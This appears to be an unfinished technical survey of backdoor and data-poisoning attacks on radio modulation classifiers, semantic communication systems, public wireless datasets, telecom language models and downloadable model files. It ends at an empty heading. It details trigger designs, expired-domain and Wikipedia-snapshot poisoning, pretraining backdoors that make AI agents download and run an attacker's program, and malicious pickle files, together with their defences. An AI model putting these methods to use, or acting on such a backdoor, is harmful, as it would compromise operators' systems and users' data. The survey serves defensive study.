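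A neural network needs thousands of labelled examples to learn this task. O'Shea and West (2016), in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, released synthetic datasets so that researchers could compare their methods on the same signals. One of these, RML2016.10a, contains 220,000 examples, each with 128 I/Q pairs. It covers 11 modulations at 20 signal-to-noise ratios, from −20 to 18 dB, with 1,000 examples for each combination.

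This dataset became a standard because it was convenient. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018) used it mainly because the data and the code of a matching classifier were public. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) cited its availability and its use in earlier papers as the reasons for choosing it. *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments* (2020) called it and its successors the industry standard. Shared data makes results comparable, but if someone managed to alter a widely used copy, the changes would reach every model trained on it.

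The datasets are also dated. *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification* (2022) found that larger networks did no better than a small one on the 2018 version, and attributed this to the limited complexity of the signals. DeepSig, the company whose team made the early datasets, now offers them for "historical and educational usage" and advises researchers to build new ones from real data.

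### A trigger made by rotating the signal

In *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019) planted a backdoor in a classifier trained on the 2016 dataset. Their attacker can edit training signals and labels but has no access to the model. The attacker wants to get a forbidden signal past a security check based on modulation.

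The trigger is a small rotation. The attacker picks some QAM16 signals, turns every I/Q point in them by the same angle $\theta$, and changes their labels to 8PSK. Each point moves to

$$I' = I\cos\theta + Q\sin\theta, \qquad Q' = -I\sin\theta + Q\cos\theta$$

For example, a 10° rotation moves the point (1, 0) to about (0.98, −0.17). Its distance from the origin stays the same, so a check on signal power would not detect the change. During training, the network learns to associate the rotation with the label 8PSK. The attacker can later transmit a QAM16 signal with the same rotation, and the receiver will classify it as 8PSK.

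In a test with only these two modulations, 100 poisoned signals were enough to raise the attack success rate above 90% at all noise levels tested. Accuracy on clean signals stayed very close to that of an unpoisoned classifier, even with 400 poisoned signals.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu describe the 100 signals as 10% of all samples. The dataset has 1,000 signals per modulation at each noise level, so this appears to be 10% of one modulation's signals, or about 5% of the two-modulation set. The success rate should also be compared with random guessing. With two possible answers, a classifier that guesses because noise hides the signal gives the attacker's answer half of the time, so the trigger accounts for less of a 90% success rate on very noisy signals than on clear ones.

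### Why random rotation failed and clustering worked

Rotating the training signals by random angles stops the trigger's angle from carrying any information, but it also lowers accuracy on clean signals. Developers of image classifiers often rotate pictures in this way, because a slightly tilted stop sign is still a stop sign. When Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried this defence at 10 dB, accuracy on clean signals fell from 80% to 52%, and to 37% when the receiver also rotated incoming signals at random. Guessing between two modulations would give about 50%, so these figures probably come from the classifier for all eleven.

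Random rotation disturbs the trigger, but it also disturbs the phase, which helps distinguish one modulation from another. In principle, a network could learn to ignore a constant rotation, since the eight points of 8PSK keep their pattern when the whole circle turns, but this network did not. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu rejected the defence because it reduced accuracy, and they did not report how often the trigger still worked.

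They then examined the activations in the trained network's last hidden layer, which are the numbers the output layer uses to choose a label for each signal. A triggered QAM16 signal and a genuine 8PSK signal receive the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ.

One test measured how far each signal lies from the middle of the group. For values $X_i$ with median $\tilde{X}$, it computes

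$$\mathrm{MAD} = \operatorname{median}\,|X_i - \tilde{X}|, \qquad \text{anomaly index} = \frac{|X_i - \tilde{X}|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

and treats anything with an index above 2 as an outlier. The constant 1.4826 puts the index on the scale of a normal distribution's standard deviation. The test had some success when the attacker had poisoned 480 signals per label, or 60%. With 48, or 6%, the difference between clean and poisoned signals was not statistically significant.

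A single distance ignores direction. Suppose the clean signals scatter in every direction up to a distance of 3 from the middle, and a few poisoned ones sit close together at a distance of 2. None of the poisoned signals is an outlier by distance, but they would form a visible clump when plotted.

Clustering looks for such clumps. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used t-SNE, a method that draws points with many coordinates on a map with two or three. It gives each pair of signals a similarity $p_{ij}$ based on their activations and a similarity $q_{ij}$ based on their places on the map, and moves the points to minimise

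$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

so that signals with similar activations end up near each other. With 80 poisoned signals, the clean and poisoned ones formed separate groups, and a support vector machine told them apart with more than 98% accuracy.

That figure overstates what a defender could do. The support vector machine learned from examples marked as clean or poisoned, and a defender who had such examples marked could simply delete the poisoned signals. The experiment still shows that the backdoor leaves a trace in the activations, which a method that doesn't need marked examples might find.

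### Poison that carries the correct label

Another weakness of the rotated signals is that they are still QAM16, so their 8PSK labels are wrong. Older classifiers use statistical properties that do not change when a signal is rotated. A developer who ran one of these classifiers on the training data would find a group of signals classified as QAM16 but labeled 8PSK.

Huang, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*, removed this contradiction. Their attacker wants the receiver to mistake 8PSK for BPSK. The trigger $t$ is a burst of random values that covers 40 of a signal's 128 samples. Instead of adding it to the training data, the attacker takes genuine BPSK signals and gives each a tiny change $p$, chosen to solve

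$$\min_{p}\; \bigl\| f(y_{\text{8PSK}} + t) - f(y_{\text{BPSK}} + p) \bigr\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |p_i| \le \delta$$

Here $f$ stands for the features that the network computes from a signal, and $\delta$ limits the change to any one sample. The altered signal still looks like BPSK to a person and to older statistical methods, and its label is correct, but its features are close to those of an 8PSK signal with the trigger. A network that learns to label these features as BPSK will therefore also label 8PSK signals with the trigger as BPSK. Unlike the 2019 attack, this one requires a copy of the victim's network, or a similar one, to compute the features.

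For each noise level, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on 250 clean 8PSK signals, 150 clean BPSK signals and 100 poisoned ones. The attack succeeded almost 100% of the time at every noise level, and errors on clean signals stayed low above −5 dB. But the poisoned signals made up 20% of the training set and 40% of everything labelled BPSK. An attacker who contributes to a large public dataset would struggle to reach those shares.

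The defence was a form of activation clustering that needs no marked examples. For one label at a time, the defender simplifies the activations and divides them into two groups with k-means clustering. The signals labelled 8PSK stayed together, while those labelled BPSK separated into a clean group and a poisoned one. Longer triggers made both the attack and its detection more reliable. The attack usually needed triggers of more than 25 samples, and clustering reliably found the poison at those lengths.

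This is better evidence for clustering than the 2019 test, but k-means always returns as many groups as the user requests, so the defender has to judge whether a split is real. That is easy when 40% of a class is poisoned and much harder when 1% is.

In *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) came close to that share with a clean-label attack that succeeded more than 99% of the time when 1.4% of the training data was poisoned. They used 98,304 very clear signals (30 dB signal-to-noise ratio) with 24 modulations, recorded with software-defined radios. In their main tests, accuracy on clean signals stayed within about one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's 92.5%.

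This attacker is far more powerful than the earlier ones. Tang and colleagues imagine a dishonest employee at a company that trains models for customers, who adjusts the trigger and the model together until they fit each other. Malware on the customer's receiver then adds the trigger to signals after they arrive. We can therefore infer little from the low poisoning rate about what someone could achieve by altering only a dataset.

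### A trigger from the transmitter's amplifier

The attacks so far require someone to edit stored recordings. Salmi and Bogucka (2025) argue in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* that this is often impractical, because a well-run organisation monitors access to its datasets and can restore clean copies. They instead create the trigger in the transmitter, before anybody records the signal.

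Their simulated transmitter uses OFDM, the method of 4G and 5G, which divides data among many narrow frequencies called subcarriers and sends them together. The combined signal sometimes has high peaks. A power amplifier cannot exceed some maximum amplitude $A$, so it flattens, or clips, anything higher:

$$\tilde{s} = \begin{cases} s, & |s| < A \\ A\,e^{j\Phi}, & |s| \ge A \end{cases}$$

where $\Phi$ is the phase of the signal. The attacker finds samples just below the limit, within 10% of $A$, and raises them slightly above it. The amplifier clips them, and the extra distortion becomes the trigger. It spreads over all the subcarriers and looks much like the distortion that any amplifier produces.

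To activate the backdoor later, the attacker trains a second neural network to imitate the amplifier, uses it to estimate the distortion, and transmits that estimate on top of a legitimate signal.

In simulations with 11 modulations at 8 dB, the amplifier attack succeeded about 95% of the time with 5% of the symbols poisoned. The 2019 rotation attack needed 12% to reach the same success rate, and a 2024 attack with random I/Q patterns needed 15%. At a 5% poisoning rate, the amplifier attack succeeded more than 92% of the time from −8 to 10 dB, whereas the success rates of the other two fell below 80% and 70% in heavy noise. Accuracy on clean signals was within about 2% of the unpoisoned model's.

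The attack uses a physical trigger, but it also depends on false labels in the dataset. Salmi and Bogucka change the labels of the altered samples to the target modulation. An attacker who controls only a transmitter could not do this, so the attack needs either an accomplice where the labels are assigned or a collection system that accepts labels from whoever sends the signal.

They tested three defences:

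- Neural Cleanse searches, for each modulation, for the smallest added pattern that makes the model choose it. A backdoor should make the target modulation unusually easy to reach and push its anomaly index above 2. Here every index lay between 0.92 and 1.13. The distortion from clipping depends on the signal, so no single added pattern reproduces it.
- STRIP disturbs an incoming signal in many ways and watches the predicted label. The label of a clean signal should vary, while a trigger should hold it fixed. STRIP measures the variation as entropy, which averaged 1.83 for clean signals and 1.81 for triggered ones, too close to separate them.
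- Activation clustering should produce well-separated groups, with a silhouette score (a measure of separation that can reach 1) above 0.4. The score was about 0.07.

Neural Cleanse and STRIP failed here, as they had against Tang and colleagues' triggers. The clustering result is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues clustered the training data one label at a time, while Salmi and Bogucka compared clean and triggered test signals. The low score is a reason to be cautious about relying on clustering, but it does not show that a defender who examined the poisoned training set would have missed the attack.

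### A trigger placed where the model is most sensitive

The same researchers then looked for the best place in a signal to put a trigger. In *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026), they used SHAP, a tool that developers normally use to explain a model's decisions. SHAP estimates how much each part of an input contributes to the output by replacing parts and measuring how the output changes.

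The researchers divided each OFDM symbol into 10 or 20 windows and replaced windows at random with pieces of other signals. They put the trigger in the window that had the largest average effect on the target modulation's score. They made the trigger by combining the typical shape of the target modulation's signals in that window with the main direction in which those signals vary. They kept the trigger 15 to 24 dB weaker than the surrounding signal, or about 3% to 0.4% of that signal's power.

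Salmi and Bogucka call this a black-box attack, because the attacker has the training data but does not know the model's design or parameters. Computing SHAP values still requires a model's outputs, so the attacker would have to query the victim's model or train a surrogate.

The table gives the attack success rates against a convolutional network, the type that most of these studies use:

| SNR | Trigger at random places | Random I/Q patterns | SHAP-guided trigger |
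|---|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 22.7% | 41.4% | 68.7% |
| −4 dB | 39.3% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| 8 dB | 65.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| 16 dB | 73.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

In heavy noise, the SHAP-guided trigger worked far better than the randomly placed trigger and the random I/Q patterns. At 16 dB, it still beat the randomly placed trigger but only matched the random I/Q patterns. Its success rates were similar against two other types of network.

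The result at −16 dB is surprising because the trigger has less than a thousandth of the noise's power. The noise is about 40 times stronger than the signal, and the trigger is at least 30 times weaker than the signal. Classifiers sometimes assign most very noisy signals to one modulation. If that modulation was the target, many of the reported successes would have occurred without any trigger. The study does not report the success rate for untriggered signals, which would show whether this happened.

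The study's 4% poisoning rate is the share of samples altered within a signal, whereas the 5% in the amplifier study is the share of poisoned symbols. Salmi and Bogucka define the share of poisoned symbols in this study too but report no value for it, so comparing the two percentages does not show which attack needs less poisoning.

The SHAP-guided trigger evaded the three defences about as well as the amplifier trigger. Clustering detected it in 8% of cases, compared with 72% for the attack with random I/Q patterns. The Neural Cleanse indices ranged from 0.92 to 1.13 and matched those in the amplifier study to two decimal places, even though the trigger and signals were different. An independent repeat of these tests would be valuable.

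### What the radio channel does to a trigger

Someone who edits an image file knows exactly which pixel values the model will receive. A radio attacker has much less control. If a legitimate sender transmits $x$ and an attacker elsewhere transmits a trigger $t$ at the same time, the receiver gets roughly

$$y = h\,x + h_t\,t + n$$

where $n$ is noise. The complex numbers $h$ and $h_t$ describe fading, the change that each signal undergoes on its way. Multiplication by $h_t$ strengthens or weakens the trigger and also rotates it. If the rotation happens to be 90°, everything the attacker put into the I values arrives in the Q values. The rotation can change completely when the attacker or the receiver moves by a fraction of a wavelength, which at 3.5 GHz is under 9 centimetres. Echoes from buildings add delayed copies that smear the pattern.

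The receiver then aligns itself in time, corrects for the sender's channel and may discard values that do not fit the expected modulation. Tang and colleagues add that a signal's I/Q points depend on the data it carries, so a fixed trigger that blends into one signal can stand out in the next. Some classifiers convert the samples into a picture of frequency over time, as in some tests in *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025), and the trigger has to survive that conversion too.

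A constant rotation is an especially fragile trigger. Receivers commonly estimate and remove the rotation that the channel causes, and depending on how they estimate it, they could also remove the trigger. However, the attacker in the 2019 paper sends the whole signal, so the trigger and the signal pass through the same channel. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu found that the attack worked under different channel conditions, and argued that the attacker does not need to know the channel.

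Later studies rely on this result more than they should. Huang and colleagues assume that the channel leaves the trigger unchanged. The amplifier study cites the 2019 paper for the same point, but its trigger is a separate waveform that passes through its own channel, $h_t$, and must arrive at the right moment to overlap someone else's signal. The SHAP study is more realistic in this respect because it inserts the trigger before transmission and then simulates fading, echoes and a random phase for the combined signal.

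### Backdoors in semantic communication

Timing mattered a great deal in semantic communication, a candidate technology for 6G that uses neural networks at both ends of a radio link. The sender's network compresses an image into a few radio symbols rather than delivering every bit exactly, and the receiver's network rebuilds the image or identifies what it shows.

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel*, simulated two senders that transmit images to one receiver at the same time. The receiver has to use the single mixed signal to recover both images and assign each to one of ten categories. The attacker transmits a fixed random waveform during some of the training rounds. In those rounds, the second sender's image is labeled with a category the attacker chose instead of the correct one, while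 everything about the first sender stays unchanged. Like the amplifier attack, this attack therefore requires both a transmission and corrupted labels.

After training, the waveform made the receiver mislabel the second sender's images over a wide range of trigger strengths and poisoning rates. The receiver assigned the attacker's category to the first sender's images only about 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among ten categories. Without the trigger, average accuracy fell by 0.07%. The rebuilt images also stayed close to normal quality, so a person looking only at them would see nothing wrong.

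Those results assumed perfect timing. When the trigger arrived with a different delay from the one used in training, the success rate dropped to the level of guessing. The attacker could recover most of the lost success rate by varying the delay during training. The attack kept about 95% of its original success rate with 5 possible delays and about 92% with 10. The trigger in this test had a tenth of the legitimate signal's power, but at the study's SNR of 20 dB, that is still about ten times the noise power.

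As a defence, the developer adds waveforms to the received signal during training, as the attacker does, but chooses them at random and keeps the correct labels, so the network learns to ignore them. The attack success rate fell to around the level of guessing at every setting tested, and accuracy on clean signals rose by 0.32%. Random rotation had severely reduced the modulation classifier's accuracy. This defence may have avoided that loss because an added waveform resembles the interference that a receiver has to tolerate anyway.

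Sagduyu and colleagues generated the defender's waveforms independently of the attacker's, so the defender does not need to know the exact trigger. But both sets came from the same kind of random process, so the test does not show whether the defence would stop another kind of trigger, such as amplifier distortion.

In *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025) used the condition of the channel as the trigger, rather than a waveform. The attacker trains the whole system and supplies it to the victim. During training, most images pass through a normal channel, and the network learns to rebuild them. The rest pass through a channel with a chosen noise level or type of fading, and for these the network learns to output one fixed picture.

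In simulations, the false picture appeared in 99% to 100% of cases, even when the attacker poisoned only 1% of the training examples. The noise and fading that destroy other triggers activate this one. It could go off by itself when a vehicle drives from open country into a dense city, or an attacker could set it off with a simple jammer.

The noise version is less subtle than its success rate suggests. In the main test, the system worked normally at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, and the backdoor activated at −15 dB, where the noise is about 30 times stronger than the signal. An ordinary receiver would probably produce an obviously damaged image at that level, so the danger is that the victim instead gets a clear and convincing false one. The fading version works without such extreme noise, but it lowered the quality of normal images by 3 to 6 dB, which a buyer might notice if they had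 a clean model for comparison.

Adding random waveforms might not protect against this attack, because the attack uses no foreign waveform. A buyer could instead send different images through the system under many noise levels and types of fading. If the system outputs the same picture for every image under one of those conditions, the model has a backdoor.

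## Publicly hosted datasets and model files

Several of the attacks on modulation classifiers assumed that an attacker could edit the training data. How realistic that assumption is depends on how the data reaches the developer. Several parties handle public datasets and pre-trained models before the developer receives them.

### From a recording to someone else's model

UCLA's *WiSig* is a typical case. It contains 10 million Wi-Fi packets from 174 transmitters and is meant for training models that identify a device by small quirks in its radio signal. The researchers recorded the packets in a testbed in four sessions over a month. Their scripts found the packets in the raw recordings, removed the access point's replies and kept the first 256 samples of each packet. The laboratory put the processed data on Google Drive and the scripts on GitHub. A user downloads the data, loads it with a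 script, trains a model and perhaps publishes that model for others to fine-tune.

Different people can alter the data at each step:

| Step | Who has access | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The researchers, and anyone transmitting within range | The signals; the researchers also control the labels |
| Processing | Whoever writes or runs the scripts | Signals, labels and the choice of examples |
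| Hosting | The account holder, the hosting company, or someone who breaks into either | The whole file |
| Copying to another site | Whoever uploads the copy | Everything in that copy |
| Download and loading | Whoever maintains the loading script | The data as the user receives it, and the user's computer |
| Reuse | Whoever publishes a derived dataset or a pre-trained model | Everything that later users build on it |

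Changes in the early steps are hard to find afterwards. All the WiSig transmitters used the same false network address, so a packet's contents do not show which device sent it. The labels come from the researchers' record of which device was transmitting. If someone swapped two labels, checking the packets' contents would not expose the swap.

A user could reprocess the raw recordings and compare the results. But the recordings take up 1.4 terabytes, and UCLA estimates that processing them would take a few days. The university recommends starting with the prepared subsets, which are 1 to 2.5 gigabytes each.

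The licences of WiSig and of RadioML, the collection used in most of the modulation experiments, let anyone share a modified version for non-commercial use if they credit the source. A copy is therefore not suspicious just because it differs from the original.

### How wireless datasets are hosted

A host can protect later users by giving each release a version number and publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code. A digital signature also lets users verify who issued the file.

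The download pages of some well-known wireless datasets offer little of this. DeepSig no longer supports its RadioML dataset. In *5G-NIDD*, Samarakoon, Siriwardhana and colleagues recorded normal traffic and simulated attacks on a 5G test network in Finland so that others could train intrusion detectors.

| Dataset | Where users download it | File format | Version or date | Hash or signature on the page |
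|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadioML 2016.10A | DeepSig's website | Pickle | Version in the name | None |
| RadioML 2018.01A | DeepSig's website | HDF5 | Version in the name | None |
| WiSig | Google Drive | Zip files; the scripts produce pickle files | None | None |
| 5G-NIDD | IEEE DataPort, with a second copy at Finland's Fairdata service | Network captures and CSV tables | DOI; last updated December 2022 | None |

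5G-NIDD has the best record of the four because it has a DOI, which is a permanent identifier, and its page gives the date of the last change. But a DOI identifies the dataset's record, not the contents of its files, so users cannot use it to check whether two downloads are the same.

A DOI does not reliably identify a dataset's makers either. TIB, a German research library, has issued new DOIs for RadioML data that credit researchers who later used the data, instead of its makers, O'Shea and West or DeepSig. TIB's record *DeepSig dataset* lists Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2025), *RML2016.10a* lists Waqas, Ashraf and Zakwan (2024), and *RADIOML 2018.01A* lists Wu, Wei and Zhou (2024). This looks like careless cataloguing, and nothing suggests tampering. Still, a newcomer who trusted the DOI would be wrong about who could vouch for the data.

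Other datasets are spread over many sites. *A Review of Open Access WiFi Fingerprinting Datasets for Indoor Positioning* (Feng, Nguyen and Luo, 2024) found more than 50 public datasets on multiple platforms, with no standard format. NetsLab, a research group in Dublin, distributes its O-RAN intrusion data through Kaggle, a general data-science site. The UCLA laboratory that made WiSig put its drone recordings, *UAVSig*, on a research repository and warns that the site sometimes fails to load, which gives users a reason to pass copies to one another.

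Version labels can be confusing even when they exist. In *Stable WiFi RF Datasets for Device Fingerprinting*, Elmaghbub and Hamdaoui (2024) marked their release note "Version 3", but the file has "v2" in its name. A user who found that the data had changed would struggle to tell whether the change was a correction or an attack.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Most poisoning studies assume that the attacker can get poisoned data into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker would do this and found two methods that need little money or skill.

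Split-view poisoning, named by Carlini and colleagues, targets datasets distributed as lists of links. LAION-400M, for example, lists the web addresses and captions of about 400 million images, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. Some of those websites' domain names have since expired, and anyone can buy one and put a different image at the old address. The term "split-view" refers to the difference between the original image, which the dataset's makers saw, and the poisoned one that later users download.

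In 2023, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M or the similar COYO-700M for $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.02% to 0.79% of each of ten datasets, according to the paper's text, though a table in the same paper gives lower figures for some of them, down to 0.01%. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000, because collecting the links had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed in that time.

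Shares this small can be enough to poison a model. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in a local copy. They chose images whose captions already suited the attack, because someone who buys a domain cannot change the captions. The model misclassified the target image in 60% of trials. In a second test, the attack made a filter for sexual content reject a harmless image more than 90% of the time.

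To find out whether people still downloaded these old lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no poisoned data, and a search of two datasets found no sign that anyone else had.

The second method is called frontrunning, or snapshot poisoning. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but many language models train on copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes on fixed dates. A false edit that is online when the copy is made stays in that copy for good. The copying software goes through the articles in order and at a steady pace, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach article $i$:

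$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the time the new copy starts, and the bracketed term is how long the software took to reach the article last time. If the last copy began at midnight and reached the article at 07:40, a new copy that begins at 02:00 should reach it at about 09:40.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour on average, and that 32% of removals take longer than that. Assuming edits made at the best moment, they calculated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles were open to this attack. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. These estimates come from past edits, and the researchers changed nothing on the site. The estimates leave out blocked accounts and limits on rapid editing, so nobody is likely to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia at once, though poisoning only a few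 articles would be much easier.

Wikipedia has two plausible defences against snapshot poisoning. It could copy its articles in random order. If copying takes 24 hours and editors need 2.5 hours to remove a false edit, that edit has only about a 10% chance of being online when its article is copied. Wikipedia could also hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime.

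A dataset's makers can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of every image, so that users can discard any image that no longer matches. The makers of six of the datasets adopted this defense after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. However, the check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash.

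Most wireless datasets are less exposed to both methods. RadioML, WiSig and 5G-NIDD contain the recordings themselves rather than links to them, so an attacker couldn't alter them by buying expired domains. The attacker would have to take over the host's account or persuade people to use a false copy. But replacing a RadioML file would give the attacker control of every signal and label in it, whereas buying a few domains gives control of only a fraction of a percent of the images and none of the captions.

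Old links are the closest wireless equivalent of the expired domains. One of the TIB records points to an earlier address of DeepSig's website, and such addresses remain in papers and loading scripts for years. If an owner let one lapse, whoever bought it could offer a poisoned dataset there. Publishing hashes would take little effort, since a finished recording should not change.

Snapshot poisoning needs data that outsiders can edit. A platform that publishes volunteers' sensor reports at regular intervals could be poisoned this way, but fixed recordings could not. Precise timing would matter less on such a platform than on Wikipedia, unless someone reviewed the reports and removed false ones.

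### Language models trained on telecom documents

Web-scale poisoning matters more directly for language models, which telecom companies hope to use to read standards, check settings and diagnose faults. *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent family of such models. The largest averaged 89.64% on seven tests from GSMA, the mobile operators' association, and outscored the general-purpose models it was compared with.

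The developers started from Qwen3.5, a general language model, and trained it further on 104,880 examples. They made them from public material, including 3GPP and O-RAN standards, research papers, operators' documents, textbooks, existing question sets and the source code of srsRAN, an open-source base station. For fault diagnosis, they paired signal measurements from test drives with records of the network's configuration. Other language models wrote much of the step-by-step reasoning in the examples.

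Some of these sources would be much harder for outsiders to alter than others. 3GPP approves changes to its standards in meetings and publishes numbered versions, so a false sentence would have to get past many engineers from competing companies. Nobody reviews a web page or a public question set with the same care. Qwen3.5 also carries over whatever it learned before the telecom training began.

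Wang and colleagues checked their examples by rerunning calculations in Python, testing fault diagnoses against fixed rules, and having an independent model finish each line of reasoning to see whether it reached the right answer. These checks should catch many mistakes by the models that wrote the reasoning. But they mostly compare an answer with its source, so they could miss a false statement in the source, and they are not designed to find a backdoor.

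### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned samples needed to attack a large language model hardly grows with the size of its training data. Researchers had expected large datasets to make these models hard to poison, because an attack that needs, say, 0.1% of the data requires more poison as the dataset grows. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

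With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it failed. The poisoned documents had about 1,680 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), so their share of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens was

$$\frac{250 \times 1680}{260\,000\,000\,000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

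The share was 0.0035% for the smallest model. The poisoning rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether such an attack will work on a language model, and the number of poisoned documents is a much better one.

In a second experiment, closer to the telecom case, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests, and mixed in poisoned examples in which it complied after a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well with 1,000 clean examples as with 100,000. TelecomGPT-R1 used 92,380 examples at the corresponding stage, so the size of such a dataset offers little protection.

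The figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which Souly and colleagues measured at the end of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a related experiment, additional training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

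In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison, and then put them through three further stages of clean training.

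The backdoor survived. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, the largest agent ran the harmful command on 92.7% of the test prompts, the middle one on 51.9%, and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest agent ran the command on only 10.5%. On ordinary requests, the poisoned agents almost never ran the command and did about as well as clean ones, so a normal performance test would not have exposed them.

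The headline success rates are higher than the rate for a single try, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a single harmful command as a success. If every try had the same chance $p$, the success rate would be $1-(1-p)^{32}$, so an 8% chance per try would produce a rate of about 93%. The headline rates therefore do not mean that the agent misbehaves nine times in ten, although the measure makes sense for an agent that meets the trigger many times.

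The amount of poison was also large, since a share of 0.1% came to roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The 250 documents in the earlier study are therefore enough to plant a simple backdoor, but that result doesn't show that 250 are enough for a reliable attack on a finished assistant.

For telecom, the form of the poisoned data may matter as much as the amount. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than sample conversations in which the agent obeyed it (92.7% against 3.2% for the largest model with the file-path trigger). The successful documents resembled change logs, manual pages and answers on technical forums. A developer of a telecom assistant would want to collect this kind of text, and a filter for odd conversations would miss the poisoned documents.

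Hu and colleagues therefore have more confidence in checking what an agent does. An operator could run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only listed commands and require an engineer's approval for risky ones. These limits would help regardless of the trigger and would also catch accidental errors. They help less when a model only gives advice, since an engineer may act on a wrong answer.

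### Files that run code when they load

A downloaded model can do harm in two ways. Its parameters, or weights, may contain a backdoor that does harm through the model's predictions. The file may also contain a program that runs as soon as someone opens it. Such a program could steal passwords or alter other files before the model makes any predictions, even if the model itself works perfectly.

The second danger often comes from pickle, a common way of saving data in Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can include any command. In 2024, researchers reported that about 100 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, ran malicious code on any computer that loaded them (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*).

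Datasets can pose the same danger. DeepSig distributes RadioML 2016.10A as a pickle file, and the WiSig scripts also save their output as pickle files. Someone who replaced one of these files could attack the user's computer without poisoning any signals. RadioML 2018.01A uses HDF5, which is designed to store data rather than commands.

Hidden code and backdoors also need different remedies. Formats such as Safetensors store only the model's numbers, so loading them does not run hidden code. But converting a poisoned model to Safetensors preserves its backdoor, because the backdoor is in the numbers. Scanners that search files for suspicious commands miss the backdoor for the same reason.

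*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction between data poisoning and model poisoning to language models. A developer who downloads a finished model is exposed to both.

Warnings about dangerous files do not always reach the people who use them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged, mostly to see where other software used them:

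| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 code repositories |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned versions by others | 136 (0.8%) | 419 new models |
| Public demonstration apps | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

One sentiment classifier appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 apps. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to the safer file format.

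These numbers measure exposure, not successful attacks. The scanner flags files that could be dangerous, and the most frequently mentioned model was a test file from Hugging Face. A mention in code does not prove that the program loads the model. The study covers models of every kind, so it gives no rate for telecom.

Nguyen and colleagues searched 1,156 program files for recurring patterns in how developers load models. They found no pattern in which developers checked where a model came from or removed unsafe parts. Some developers had switched on an option that lets a downloaded model run its own code.

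### Hashes, signatures and records of origin

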